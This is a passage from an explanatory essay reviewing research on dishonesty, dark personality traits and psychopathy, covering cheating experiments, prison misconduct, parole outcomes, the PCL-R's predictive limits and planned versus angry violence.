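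An experiment that Shalvi and others published in 2011 supports this. Participants rolled a die under a cup and earned $1 for each point they reported. Some rolled once, and others rolled three times but were supposed to report only the first roll. The second group lied more, apparently because reporting a number they had really seen felt less dishonest than inventing one. Both groups were equally safe from detection, so a person restrained only by fear of getting caught would not have needed that excuse to lie. Later online versions of the experiment have had mixed results.

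Heck and colleagues reanalysed 5,002 responses from 16 studies in which people either claimed a single prize or did not. They estimated that 26% of people were willing to lie, with a plausible range of 19% to 34%. The individual studies vary widely, and applying the formula to their raw figures gives about 2% in one and 48% in another. The overall figure is lower than in Gerlach's meta-analysis, perhaps partly because the choice was all-or-nothing, so a person who would report a two as a four had no small lie to tell.

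### Which traits go with cheating

Honesty-Humility, a trait that covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed, was by far the best predictor of cheating in the pooled studies. An estimated 38% of people one standard deviation below average on the trait, who score lower than about five sixths of the population, were willing to lie, compared with 15% of people one standard deviation above average.

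That is a large difference, but many liars still have unremarkable personalities. If scores follow a bell curve, these estimates imply that about a third of people willing to lie have above-average Honesty-Humility.

The link is partly circular, because one item in the questionnaire asks whether the person would steal a million dollars if they knew they could never get caught. But modesty and lack of greed also predicted whether people cheated, and the link was no weaker when people filled in the questionnaire at least two weeks before the task. People seem to know roughly what they would do in the cashier's position, and many admit it in a questionnaire.

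Heck and colleagues also tested whether fearful people cheat less. They expected anxiety to restrain greedy people even in a task with no real risk, because anxious people might worry about sanctions anyway. They found evidence against this. If people were honest in these tasks mostly because they feared punishment, we would expect fearful people to be more honest, so the result makes it more plausible that honest participants were following their conscience.

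Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler proposed in 2018 that psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and similar traits share a common core, which they call the dark factor of personality, or D. Hilbig (2022), in *The Dispositional Essence of Proactive Social Preferences*, quotes their definition of D as the tendency to maximise one's own utility while "disregarding, accepting, or malevolently provoking disutility for others", together with beliefs that justify doing so. D overlaps strongly with low Honesty-Humility, but *Theoretical and empirical dissociations between the Dark Factor of Personality and Honesty-Humility* treats the two as distinct, partly because D carries more information about a person's empathy and distrust of others.

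In *Filling in the missing pieces*, Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck (2024) gave 1,916 people two opportunities to cheat, about five weeks apart. All the dark traits were associated with dishonesty, almost entirely because of what the traits have in common. Self-control and impulsiveness were unrelated to dishonesty.

This suggests that the callous and selfish side of psychopathy affects cheating in a safe task, while the impulsive side makes little difference. That fits the bookkeeper's calculation quite well, because self-control helps a selfish person resist a gain that would bring a larger loss later, and a lie that nobody can detect brings no later loss. The definition of D also doesn't include fear or patience, so D might predict how much people cheat without predicting how they react to a threat.

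The tendency to cheat is fairly stable. *Cheat, cheat, repeat* (Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues, 2024) measured dishonesty three times over up to three years, using different tasks and offering either money or an escape from tedious work. In most cases the same people tended to be dishonest each time. Repeated testing could therefore help researchers identify individual cheaters. If 40% of people always report heads and the rest report honestly, someone who reports heads on one coin flip has a 57% chance of being a liar, and someone who reports heads on three separate occasions has an 84% chance.

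A dark trait questionnaire is a much poorer substitute. In *Dark personality traits and deception, and the short dark tetrad (SD4)* (Rassin, de Roos and van Dongen, 2024), 9.9% of 751 people exaggerated their results on a puzzle task. The cheaters scored higher on all four dark traits, but their scores overlapped so much with those of honest people that no cut-off could separate the two groups. An employer who rejected high scorers would turn away many honest applicants and still hire some who cheat.

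### Cheating by students

Students who cheat in exams or essays face some risk of punishment, and what they gain matters more to them than a few dollars. Williams, Nathanson and Paulhus (2010) surveyed students and found that those who admitted cheating scored higher on all three dark triad traits. When the predictors were considered together, only psychopathy still predicted cheating. *The Dark Tetrad and academic dishonesty*, a systematic review, gives a standardised coefficient of 0.50 for psychopathy, which is large for a personality trait.

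People who are proud of breaking rules may also be more willing to admit it, so the researchers repeated the study using plagiarism that the software Turnitin had detected in students' essays, and found a similar pattern. Students with poor verbal ability were also more likely to plagiarise, whatever their personality. They may have needed the help more, or been worse at disguising what they had copied, since the software records only the plagiarism it detects.

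In a third study, the researchers examined why psychopathic students cheat more. Ambition without scruples and weak moral inhibitions helped to explain the link, but fear of punishment did not. These students apparently cheated more because they wanted the grade and had less conscience to stop them. The study didn't vary the risk, so it couldn't show how they would have reacted to a higher one.

Other student studies are less consistent. *The Dark Tetrad and academic dishonesty* covers ten studies of cheating, several of which found the strongest link with psychopathy. In two others, Machiavellianism was the only dark trait clearly and positively associated with cheating once the researchers controlled for the other traits. *The role of personality traits and moral disengagement in academic dishonesty* describes the evidence for Machiavellianism as weak. Some of the disagreement may come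 from treating all cheating alike. Machiavellian students prefer plagiarism to copying in exams, according to a later paper by Paulhus and Daniel Jones, and a student who copies in an exam hall is much easier to catch in the act.

### Adding a threat of punishment

That later paper, *Duplicity Among the Dark Triad* (Jones and Paulhus, 2017), comes closest to testing both predictions. In its first study, 292 online workers chose heads or tails and pressed a button to flip a virtual coin for a bonus. The instructions said that a software glitch made it possible to flip more than once and asked people to flip only once, to be fair. In fact, the coin always lost on the first two flips and won on the third, so everyone was tempted to flip again, and the researchers could record who did.

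In the second study, 441 workers did the same task. Half got a warning that there would be random checks and that anyone who had flipped more than once would have their work rejected. On this platform, a rejection goes on a worker's record and makes it harder to find work later, so the threat combined a sanction with a loss of reputation.

The third study tested whether Machiavellian people need mental effort to stay cautious. Participants watched a short foreign-language interview, and some had to ignore the English subtitles, which is supposed to weaken self-control. All of them then played the coin game. In the fourth study, 254 people guessed five times which of three doors was the winner, and later reported their number of wins for a bonus. The game was set up so that everyone won exactly once, so anyone who reported more wins was deliberately lying.

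The table shows the share of people who cheated and how strongly each trait correlated with cheating.

| Study | Cheated | Psychopathy | Machiavellianism | Narcissism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: coin, no threat | 13% | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 2: coin, no threat | 17% | 0.17 | 0.21 | not significant |
| 2: coin, threat of checks | 10% | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 3: coin after a video | about 21% | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
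| 4: false report of wins | 8% | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

A fifth study measured something closer to self-deception. In it, 262 people rated how familiar they were with 90 names and terms, 18 of which did not exist. Only narcissism was clearly associated with claiming too much knowledge. Since the questionnaire was anonymous and participants had nothing to gain, Jones and Paulhus think narcissistic people believe their own exaggerations. This may be why narcissism was unrelated to the deliberate lies in the fourth study.

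The third study is hard to interpret. Machiavellianism predicted cheating only among people who had to ignore the subtitles, and Jones and Paulhus conclude that tiredness made Machiavellian people reckless. In the abstract they describe this as cheating under high risk, but they don't mention a warning when they describe the procedure. If there was no warning, it is odd that Machiavellianism didn't predict cheating among the rested participants, because it did in the first two studies when there was no threat. Other researchers have struggled to replicate the effect of such tiring tasks on self-control.

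### More cheating, or less response to risk?

Jones and Paulhus conclude from the second study that psychopathic people go on cheating when punishment is a serious risk, whereas Machiavellian people hold back. But a correlation between psychopathy and cheating that stays the same under threat shows only that high scorers still cheat more than low scorers. Both groups may cheat less than they would without the threat.

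In the study's statistical model, the threat reduced the odds of cheating by about 42% for a person with average scores on all three traits. The reduction was about 33% for someone one standard deviation above average on psychopathy and average on the other two. It was much larger, about 74%, for someone equally high on Machiavellianism alone. So psychopathy mainly raised the level of cheating, and the more psychopathic participants still seem to have responded to the threat.

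None of these estimates is precise, because only about 22 people cheated under threat. The difference in how Machiavellian people responded just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045), and the relation between psychopathy and cheating could plausibly have been anywhere from half to two and a half times as strong under threat as without it. Jones and Paulhus suggest that narcissistic people may be flexible too, but people who scored high on narcissism cheated relatively more when there was a threat.

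The Machiavellianism result is what we would expect from prudential rule-following. A cold but careful person may well score higher on that scale than on the psychopathy scale, which combines callousness with recklessness. Self-control made no difference in Hilbig and colleagues' tasks, where cheating was safe, but it could matter a good deal when cheaters have something to lose.

Heck and colleagues tested a weaker form of sensitivity to risk. Claiming to have won a coin flip is less suspicious than claiming to have won a one-in-six roll of a die, so people who care only about appearances should lie more when a win is more likely. People low in Honesty-Humility showed no sign of doing this more than others. But nobody could have punished them for lying, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of real sanctions.

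Few experiments on honesty vary the risk of punishment, which Shalvi and colleagues consider a major gap in the research, and few of those also measure dark traits. *Experimental evidence of the effect of financial incentives and detection on dishonesty* (2022) varied both the pay and the chance of detection in a task with ten unsolvable puzzles. Over-reporting averaged only about 14% when there was no chance of detection and the pay per puzzle was good, and it did not exceed 16% in any condition. Higher pay went with less cheating, the reverse of what Becker's model predicts for a selfish person. These averages could still hide a minority who weigh the pay against the risk of being caught.

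Even cheating under a threat isn't necessarily reckless. The bonus in Jones and Paulhus's coin game was about 25 cents. If a rejection would cost a worker $5 in lost pay and future work, cheating pays whenever the chance of a check is below 5%. The warning didn't include the odds of a check. A worker who thought it was a bluff could have calmly calculated that flipping again was worth the risk, and a cynical person is probably quicker than most to suspect a bluff.

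## Judging prison conduct and the risk after release

Prisoners have more at stake than a 25-cent bonus. Staff watch them, search their cells and can punish a breach within days, and a bad record can delay release by months or years. After release, they have much more privacy, although parole officers monitor many of them for a time. Punishment for a new crime may also have to wait for a trial a year away.

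A callous man who follows rules out of prudence should behave well in prison and worse after release. An impulsive man should behave badly in both settings, and a man who has come to accept the rules should behave well in both.

### Misconduct inside

Prisoners with higher PCL-R scores tend to break more rules in custody. Guy and colleagues (2005) pooled the studies of adults. *A Large-Scale Meta-Analysis Relating the Hare Measures of Psychopathy to Antisocial Conduct* (Leistico, Salekin and colleagues, 2007) covered 95 studies and 15,826 people, including adolescents, and examined new charges after release as well as misconduct in institutions. The table gives both sets of results as standardised mean differences, which are positive when rule-breakers scored higher than people who kept the rules.

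| Outcome | Total score | Factor 1 | Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive misconduct (Guy and colleagues) | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Non-aggressive misconduct (Guy and colleagues) | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| All misconduct (Leistico and colleagues) | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| New charges after release (Leistico and colleagues) | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Violent acts, inside or outside (Leistico and colleagues) | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
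| Non-violent acts, inside or outside (Leistico and colleagues) | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.60 |

The total score predicted violent and non-violent acts about equally well, and the difference between the effects, 0.47 and 0.59, could be due to chance. Factor 2, the impulsive and antisocial half of the checklist, predicted better than Factor 1, the interpersonal and emotional half, in every row. Across all outcomes in the larger analysis, the total score had an effect of 0.55, so the average rule-breaker scored higher than 71% of those who kept the rules.

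Factor 2's link to misconduct and recidivism combined was weaker in the United States (0.42) than in Canada (0.63) or Europe (0.62). Guy and colleagues also found weaker effects in American studies of misconduct alone. American samples contained about twice as many people from ethnic minorities, and Leistico and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of country from that of ethnicity. The link was also stronger among hospital patients (0.66) than among people in prisons and jails (0.55). Factor 1's link did not differ reliably by country or setting.

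Smaller studies had similar results. Edens, Poythress and colleagues gave the Psychopathic Personality Inventory to 131 male inmates. Its impulsive and antisocial dimension predicted aggressive and non-aggressive misconduct moderately well, while its fearless dominance dimension predicted neither. *Predicting Institutional Violence* followed 114 men in a Mexico City prison for three months. The interpersonal, lifestyle and antisocial parts of the PCL-R all predicted violence, but the emotional part, which covers callousness and lack of remorse, did not. Callous men may have behaved themselves because guards were watching, but it could also be that callousness has little to do with violence, or that 114 men were too few to reveal a modest link.

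### Why close supervision leaves so much misconduct

Many inmates break rules even under supervision. In *Predicting Offenders' Institutional Misconduct and Recidivism*, researchers checked inmates' files after about 18 months on average. By then, 38% had a record of violent misconduct and 59% had a record of non-violent misconduct, such as possessing prohibited items. 39% had earned privileges for good behaviour, such as temporary release or work outside.

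The bookkeeper's calculation suggests some reasons why a prisoner might break rules. Phones and drugs are scarce in prison, so breaking a rule to get them can bring a large gain. Someone who has already lost his job, reputation and freedom may have little more to lose from a sanction. The threat of a delayed release also deters him less if that release is far off. If he values each year at 70% of the year before, a year of freedom ten years from now is worth less than 3% of a year of freedom today.

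None of this matters much if a prisoner doesn't weigh consequences at all, and men with high Factor 2 scores are especially likely to act before thinking about a guard. Other inmates may also provoke or threaten them every day, and they can't walk away.

Misconduct records depend on supervision. Prisons forbid things that are legal outside, and staff who search more cells find more contraband, so a strict prison could have more recorded misconduct than a lax one even if its inmates behaved better. A careful inmate who gets others to carry his drugs may have a clean file. Researchers who use misconduct records to look for prudent psychopaths will therefore tend to miss those who avoid getting caught.

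### Behaviour on conditional release

A prisoner on conditional release lives in the community, but an officer checks on him and can send him back to prison for breaking the conditions. Hart, Kropp and Hare (1988), in *Performance of Male Psychopaths Following Conditional Release From Prison*, rated 231 white men on an early version of the checklist before release and then read their supervision files.

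Of the men with low scores, 23.5% violated their release conditions, compared with 48.9% of those with medium scores and 65.2% of those with high scores. The estimated probability of staying out of prison for at least a year was 0.80 for low scorers, 0.54 for medium scorers and 0.38 for high scorers. High scorers also had their release suspended more often and gave their supervisors more trouble. The checklist improved the prediction even after the researchers accounted for several facts about the men's criminal history and background.

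The threat of an immediate return to prison should have given a purely prudent man good reason to comply. Most of the high scorers failed anyway, which suggests that prudence doesn't reliably restrain people with high total scores. But more than a third of them lasted a year. These could be the callous men with better self-control, or just men who were lucky or had somewhere decent to live. The published summary gives only total scores, which aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

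Conditions of release often include things like keeping appointments, so a man can violate them without committing a crime. Some of these failures count as failures only because the men were under supervision.

### Winning release

A prisoner has good reason to behave prudently at a parole hearing, because he knows that the board is judging him and that a good impression can help him get released. Porter, Ten Brinke and Wilson (2009), in *Crime Profiles and Conditional Release Performance of Psychopathic and Non-Psychopathic Sexual Offenders*, reviewed the files of 310 men in Canadian federal prisons. Psychopathic offenders were about 2.5 times as likely as the others to succeed when they applied for conditional release, despite longer criminal histories and a high rate of reoffending.

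According to *Early release too easy for psychopaths* (Spears, 2010), a newspaper report on the study, 90 of the 310 men counted as psychopathic. Their advantage in gaining early release was similar for sexual offenders (2.43 times) and for others (2.79 times). Porter told the newspaper that boards rely on reports from therapists and case managers, so these men were "probably putting on a good show for everyone".

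The explanation is plausible, especially since high scorers tend to have worse prison records and so are unlikely to have earned release through better conduct. But it is an inference from files, and nobody compared how the men performed at their hearings. It is also unclear whether "2.5 times as likely" is a ratio of probabilities or of odds. If 30% of the other men succeeded, a ratio of probabilities would mean that 75% of the psychopathic men did, while a ratio of odds would mean only 52%.

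Some of the association between PCL-R scores and release may come from the checklist itself. One item gives points for having had a conditional release revoked, and a man is unlikely to earn those points unless a board has released him before. If the researchers counted earlier releases, being released could have raised a man's score, in addition to any effect of psychopathy on his chances of release.

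### Good behaviour in treatment

Prison treatment programmes offer a more direct comparison, because staff can rate each man's behaviour and researchers can then see what he does after release. Seto and Barbaree did this with sex offenders in Ontario and reported in 1999 that men who scored higher on psychopathy and behaved better in treatment were almost four times as likely as the other men to commit a new serious offence. This fits the idea of a manipulative man who impresses his therapist and reoffends after release.

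*Psychopathy, treatment behavior, and recidivism* (2005) re-examined the same men using more complete records from a national police database, and the earlier result did not hold. Psychopathy still predicted reoffending, but behaviour in treatment did not, and the combination of the two no longer mattered. The longer follow-up did not explain the change. The differences between groups shrank with the better records, so the first result was probably due largely to missing offences.

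Langton, Barbaree and colleagues (2006), in *Sex offenders' response to treatment and its association with recidivism*, found that among men who scored at least 25 on the PCL-R, those who responded badly to treatment committed new sexual offences sooner. This difference disappeared when the researchers left out men who had not completed the programme.

In the fuller data, a high scorer's good behaviour in treatment was unrelated to whether he offended again. So it is not the warning sign that people had inferred from the 1999 study, but it is not very reassuring either.

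### The therapeutic community that seemed to make men worse

The best-known evidence that treatment can harm psychopathic offenders comes from a secure hospital at Penetanguishene in Ontario. *Evaluation of a Maximum Security Therapeutic Community for Psychopaths* (Rice, Harris and Cormier, 1992) studied 176 men who had spent at least two years in the hospital's therapeutic community, where patients largely treated one another. It compared them with untreated offenders of similar age, criminal history and latest offence, most of whom had gone to prison. The follow-up averaged more than ten years.

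Skeem, Monahan and Mulvey (2002), in *Psychopathy, Treatment Involvement, and Subsequent Violence Among Civil Psychiatric Patients*, give the reoffending rates:

| Group | Any new offence, treated | Any new offence, untreated | Violent offence, treated | Violent offence, untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic men | 87% | 90% | 77% | 55% |
| Other men | 44% | 58% | 22% | 39% |

The programme apparently helped the non-psychopathic men. Psychopathic men who went through it reoffended about as often as those who did not, but more of the treated men reoffended violently. A popular explanation is that they learned about other people's feelings and used this knowledge to exploit them.

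The treatment was so strange that its results may have little bearing on treatment in general. Patients could not refuse or leave, and professional staff provided little supervision. Skeem and colleagues describe patients spending up to two weeks naked together in a closed room, taking food through tubes in the wall. Staff gave psychopathic patients LSD and alcohol to break down their defences. The study also matched treated and untreated men instead of assigning them at random, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure.

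Psychopathic men in the programme were more likely than the others to end up in seclusion or in a disciplinary subprogramme, and men who ended up there more often were more likely to reoffend later. The disciplined men may also have received less treatment, and Skeem and colleagues knew of no analysis that had taken this into account.

Hare, Clark and colleagues found a similar pattern for callousness alone when they followed 278 men from seven English prisons for two years. Among those with high Factor 1 scores, 86% of the men who took short courses in anger management and social skills were reconvicted, compared with 59% of the men who did not. But reconviction was also higher among those who took education and job training. Job training is unlikely to teach anyone to manipulate people, so it seems more likely that the men who took courses already differed from those who didn't.

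Later work is more hopeful. Skeem and colleagues studied 871 psychiatric patients outside the prison system, classing 72 as psychopathic and another 195 as potentially psychopathic. Enough outpatient treatment appeared to reduce violence as much in the psychopathic patients as in the others. The researchers also cite Salekin's meta-analysis of 44 studies, which found an average success rate of 62% across all treatments. Therapeutic communities had a success rate of only 25%, hardly better than the 20% without treatment. Many of those studies defined both psychopathy and success loosely. Rosenberg Larsen, in *Psychopathy Treatment and the Stigma of Yesterday's Research*, argues that the belief that psychopaths are untreatable rests largely on unscientific conclusions.

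Treatment may also improve conduct without creating much concern for others. Gillespie, Jones and Garofalo, in *Psychopathy and dangerousness*, cite a study of family therapy in which adolescents with conduct problems and callous traits behaved better even where their callousness hardly changed. Prudence might explain the improvement, but a calmer home might too.

### Separating the effect of supervision

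Leistico and colleagues found that Factor 1 predicted recidivism about as well as misconduct, with effects of 0.37 and 0.41. If coldness mattered little under supervision and a lot without it, Factor 1 should have predicted recidivism much better. Factor 2 had a larger effect outside prison (0.64) than inside (0.51), although that difference could also be due to chance. Perhaps life outside gives impulsive people more opportunities to get into trouble.

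This doesn't rule out the prudential explanation, because the analysis measured recidivism by new legal charges. A cold, careful man might commit many more offences after release and still face few charges. The misconduct and recidivism figures also come largely from different studies, so they don't compare the same men's behaviour in prison and after release.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody assigned these men to closer or looser supervision at random. Life outside differs from prison in many ways besides the number of guards. There is more alcohol, the potential victims are different, and a former prisoner may have a family to support him or no home at all. A man who behaved in prison and assaulted someone in a bar a month after release may have been responding to drink rather than to the absence of a guard. Some offenders also gain self-control as they get older.

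The way inmates are selected for supervision and release adds to the confusion. Prisons tend to put the inmates they consider most dangerous under the closest supervision, which can make supervision look useless or even harmful. Parole boards tend to release the men who seem safest, so nobody finds out what the others would have done if released.

In a fairer test, researchers would rate parolees' callousness and self-control separately, then randomly assign them to frequent or infrequent checks. They would need to measure offending independently of the checks, since more checks uncover more breaches. If prudence is what restrains callous men with good self-control, frequent checks should reduce their offending more than that of other parolees, and the benefit should disappear when the checks stop. Pooling more prison and release records can't replace such a trial.

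### From an average difference to 100 prisoners

Even a reliable difference between groups may be of little use in judging one man. Suppose 100 men are about to leave prison and 40 of them will reoffend. That is close to the rate in *Personality disorders, violence and antisocial behaviour*, where 39.3% of nearly 156,000 offenders in the comparison groups reoffended, over periods that ranged from seven months to 22 years.

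Leistico and colleagues found an effect size of 0.50 for recidivism. If the psychopathy scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points, reoffenders will average 4 points more than the others, for example 24 compared with 20. A prison might treat everyone who scores above 28 as dangerous.

- Among the 60 men who will not reoffend, 28 is one standard deviation above average. About 16% of them score higher, which makes 10 false positives.
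- Among the 40 who will reoffend, 28 is only half a standard deviation above average. About 31% score higher, so the prison correctly identifies 12.
- The other 28 reoffenders score below the cut-off, and the prison misses them.

The prison would have singled out 22 men, of whom 12 reoffended and 10 did not. Choosing 22 men at random would have picked out about 9 reoffenders, so using the checklist would have identified about three more.

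Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. With a cut-off of 20, the prison would identify 28 of the 40 reoffenders but wrongly flag 30 other men.

Rare events are much harder to predict. If only 5 of the 100 men would ever commit a very serious act of violence, and the effect is the same size, a cut-off of 28 would pick out about 17 men. Of those, 15 would never commit such an act, and the cut-off would miss three or four of the five men who would.

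In the first example, the correlation between score and reoffending is about 0.24. That can be useful for choosing which groups of prisoners get scarce places in a treatment programme, but deciding whether one man should stay in prison needs far better evidence.

### The dispute over the checklist

Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths argued in a 2020 review that research does not support the common beliefs that people with high checklist scores are dangerous, untreatable and without conscience. Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen went further in *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), proposing that courts and prisons stop letting the diagnosis shape legal outcomes at all.

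Gillespie and colleagues examined 33 earlier reviews of psychopathy and dangerousness. They combined ten meta-analyses, with about 77,000 participants, and found a correlation of 0.284 between psychopathy and measures of violence, aggression and reoffending. They concluded that psychopathy is among the strongest predictors of dangerousness in the study of mental disorders, but they rated 21 of the 33 reviews as low in quality.

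The correlation was also only 0.21 when clinicians rated the traits, as they do in prisons, compared with 0.335 for questionnaires. In many questionnaire studies, people reported both their own personality and their own aggression, which tends to inflate the correlation. The lower figure is the relevant one for decisions about prisoners, and it is close to the value in the worked example.

Critics suspect that the PCL-R predicts reoffending mostly through its items on earlier crimes, since people who have offended before are more likely to offend again whatever their personality. Gillespie and colleagues put the usual correlation for fixed risk factors such as criminal history at 0.20 to 0.30, so a clinician's psychopathy rating predicts no better than a criminal record. Hart and colleagues, however, found that the checklist improved on the criminal history variables they tested. A parole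 board that wants only a forecast doesn't need to know why the score works, but the reason matters when someone treats the forecast as evidence of a cold personality.

*An Efficient Measure of Sexual Interest in Children*, a study of men with sexual offences, reports agreement of 0.87 between PCL-R raters, but in real cases agreement can be as low as 0.45. If scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, two raters would differ by about 3 points on average when agreement is 0.87 and by about 7 when it is 0.45. One psychologist could easily score a man above the cut-off while another scores him well below it.

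What raters already know may also affect the results. In Leistico and colleagues' analysis, Factor 1 had an effect of 0.29 when the rating came before the misconduct or new offence, and 0.45 in studies where the raters might already have known what the man had done. A rater who knows that a man has just attacked a cellmate might judge him less remorseful.

The dispute is sharpest in American capital trials, where a jury may have to consider whether the defendant would be dangerous in prison. DeMatteo and colleagues objected in 2020 to using the PCL-R to predict serious violence in high-security prisons. Olver and colleagues replied that it predicts institutional violence about as well as other instruments. They also thought that counting only acts that injure someone was too narrow, since inmates can take hostages, threaten officers' families or set fire to their cells.

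The checklist predicts misconduct in general, but serious violence is so rare that most people it singles out would be false positives. Even Olver and colleagues say that no single test should decide a matter of life and death.

**Emotional traits.** Callousness may add little to predictions of rule-breaking once impulsiveness and past behaviour are known, and this is the comparison that matters most for studying prudence. In studies where the ratings came before the rule-breaking, Factor 1, which includes callousness, had an effect size of 0.29. Factor 2, which includes impulsiveness and past behaviour, had an effect size of 0.53. If rule-breakers and others were equally common, these would equal correlations of about 0.14 and 0.26. The two factors correlate at about 0.5, so much of Factor 1's apparent effect may be due to its overlap with Factor 2. Using both to predict rule-breaking would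 give Factor 2 a weight of about 0.25 and Factor 1 a weight of about 0.02.

More recently, *The four facets of the Psychopathy Checklist, Youth Version and recidivism* (Braga, Castro Rodrigues and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in 16 pooled samples of adolescents followed over time. The antisocial part of the checklist correlated at 0.22 with general recidivism and 0.24 with violent recidivism, and the lifestyle part at 0.15 and 0.17. The interpersonal and emotional parts predicted neither. The revision of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a widely used forecasting tool, reflects a similar practical conclusion. The original guide used the total PCL-R score, and the revised version uses only the antisocial part.

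*Personality disorders, violence and antisocial behaviour*, one of the newest meta-analyses, covers every kind of personality disorder, so it can't establish the risk for psychopathy alone. It estimates that offenders with a personality disorder have 2.3 times the odds of reoffending of other offenders. The raw totals, 45.4% against 39.3%, give an odds ratio of only about 1.3. The higher figure comes from comparing people within each study before averaging, which is the better method when studies differ so much in country and length.

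Factor 1 may contribute little because callousness has little effect on whether offenders break rules. Or callousness may lead some men to offend, while others who are equally callous but more careful avoid offending or avoid getting caught. Researchers could begin to distinguish these explanations by checking whether, among men with low Factor 2 scores, Factor 1 predicts offending more strongly when supervision is weak. An average across all prisoners does not show such a pattern.

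## Telling planned violence from angry violence

Prison and release records mostly count offences regardless of motive, but motive matters for judging prudence. A man who robs a shop wants the money and has time to think, so if he weighs gains against risks, a higher chance of being caught should deter him. It should have less effect on a man who hits someone in a rage, because he may not be thinking about the police at all. If callous people hurt others mainly when they expect the benefit to outweigh the risk, their violence should be mostly for gain, and it should fall when punishment becomes more likely.

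Psychologists call violence instrumental when hurting someone is a means to something else, such as money, drugs or power. They call it reactive when it is a response to frustration, threat or provocation and the aim is to do harm. Questionnaires usually use the terms proactive and reactive aggression, and they include milder acts, such as hurting someone to win a game.

### How raters code an act

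Many studies use the Aggressive Incident Coding Sheet, which the psychologist Dewey Cornell published in 1993. A rater reads the file, sometimes interviews the offender as well, and scores each incident on several scales. The four that matter most here are:

- planning, meaning how far the offender prepared the act
- goal, meaning whether he wanted something besides hurting the victim
- provocation, meaning what the victim did to him beforehand
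- arousal, meaning how angry or upset he was

Other scales cover the severity of the violence, the offender's relationship with the victim, and alcohol or drug use. The rater then gives an overall score from 1 (clearly reactive) to 4 (clearly instrumental).

Suppose a customer owes a drug dealer 500. The dealer puts a knife in his pocket, waits until the customer's flatmates have gone out, and goes round to frighten him into paying. The customer laughs and shoves him. The dealer loses his temper, stabs him and runs off without looking for the money. He planned the visit but probably not the stabbing. He had a goal, but the stabbing did nothing to achieve it. There was some provocation and a lot of anger. One careful rater might give this a 2 and another a 3.

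The threat of punishment would also have affected the dealer differently at different moments. A camera over the customer's door might have kept him at home, but it probably wouldn't have stopped him once he was furious.

Gain and planning don't always go together. Someone might snatch a phone on impulse, or brood over an insult for a week and then carry out a planned attack that gains them nothing except revenge. Planning probably matters more than the goal for predicting the effect of a sanction, because a person who planned had time to consider the consequences.

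Raters agree on these scores reasonably well. For *Psychopathic Predators?* (2013), Camp, Skeem and colleagues asked 158 male prisoners about the three most serious fights of their lives and checked the answers against files. In 26 cases that two raters scored independently, agreement was 0.81 on the overall score and between 0.73 and 0.80 on the four scales above. The raters judged 59% of the incidents clearly reactive, 14% mainly reactive, 14% mainly instrumental and 13% clearly instrumental. So nearly three quarters of the incidents were mostly responses to provocation or threat.

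### The evidence for a cold predator

Early studies suggested that psychopathic offenders' violence was more often for gain and less often emotional than other offenders' violence. Williamson, Hare and Wong (1987) found a motive of material gain in 45.2% of psychopathic offenders' violent crimes, compared with 14.6% of other offenders'. Strong emotion preceded only 2.4% of the psychopathic offenders' crimes, compared with 31.7% of the others'.

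Cornell et al. (1996), in *Psychopathy in Instrumental and Reactive Violent Offenders*, sorted offenders by their type of violence and then compared their scores on Hare's checklist. Since many violent men have committed both kinds of offence, the researchers counted anyone with at least one instrumental violent offence as an instrumental offender, and anyone with a history of only reactive violence as a reactive offender. One sample was 106 violent and non-violent inmates of a medium-security prison, and the other was 50 violent offenders whom courts had sent for evaluation before trial. In both samples, the instrumental offenders had higher psychopathy scores than the reactive ones. They were more manipulative and had less feeling for others, but they weren't simply cold planners, because they were also more impulsive and irresponsible.

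The "at least one" rule makes prolific offenders more likely to count as instrumental. Suppose 27% of violent acts are mainly or clearly instrumental, as in Camp's sample, and each act is independent of the others. A man with one violent offence then has a 27% chance of being put in the instrumental group, and a man with five has a 79% chance. People with high psychopathy scores tend to commit more offences, so they could be over-represented in that group even if each of their offences were no more calculated than anyone else's. But Cornell et al. found that the extent of the men's criminal records couldn't account for the difference, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

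*In Cold Blood* (Woodworth and Porter, 2002) examined homicides by 125 Canadian offenders and rated 93.3% of those by psychopathic offenders as primarily instrumental, compared with 48.4% of those by other offenders. If all 125 are included, these percentages correspond to 28 of 30 psychopathic offenders and 46 of 95 others. On that count, 46 of the 74 instrumental killers were not psychopathic, so an instrumental homicide is weak evidence that the killer is psychopathic.

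Woodworth and Porter suggested that psychopathic offenders might be selectively impulsive, acting rashly in small matters but holding back when the consequences are as serious as those of a homicide, which would be a form of prudence. But their study couldn't show how often prudence prevents killing, because it included only people who had killed someone, and not those who had considered it and decided against it because of the risk.

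### High scorers commit both kinds

*A Meta-Analysis Exploring the Relationship Between Psychopathy and Instrumental Versus Reactive Violence* (Blais, Solodukhin and Forth, 2014) combined 53 studies with 8,753 participants. Psychopathy correlated with both instrumental (planned) and reactive (angry) violence, and Gillespie and colleagues list both correlations as 0.33. Blais and colleagues concluded that the evidence does not support a stronger link with instrumental than with reactive violence, which weakens the image of the psychopath as a cold predator.

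There was some evidence that interpersonal traits such as manipulativeness mattered more for instrumental violence, and that Factor 2, the impulsive and antisocial half of the checklist, mattered more for reactive violence, though the lifestyle traits within Factor 2 seemed important for both. As in the wider research on dangerousness, correlations were smaller when clinicians rated the traits than when researchers used questionnaires or asked people who knew the person. Gillespie and colleagues rated the quality of the meta-analysis as low, but it is still the main source on the question, and later reviews such as *From Stable Traits to Dynamic Mechanisms* repeat its results.

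The pooled result doesn't necessarily contradict the homicide study, because the two measure different things. For example, a man with a low psychopathy score might have been in four fights, one of them for gain, and a man with a high score in ten, four of them for gain. A study that measures what share of each man's violence was instrumental would find a higher share for the high scorer, 40% compared with 25%. Counting each type separately would show that he committed more of both, because he also fought in anger six times and the low scorer three.

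A single homicide is also weak evidence about the rest of a person's violence. Someone who planned a killing may have lost his temper in several bar fights that researchers never coded.

### Mixed motives and raters who know too much

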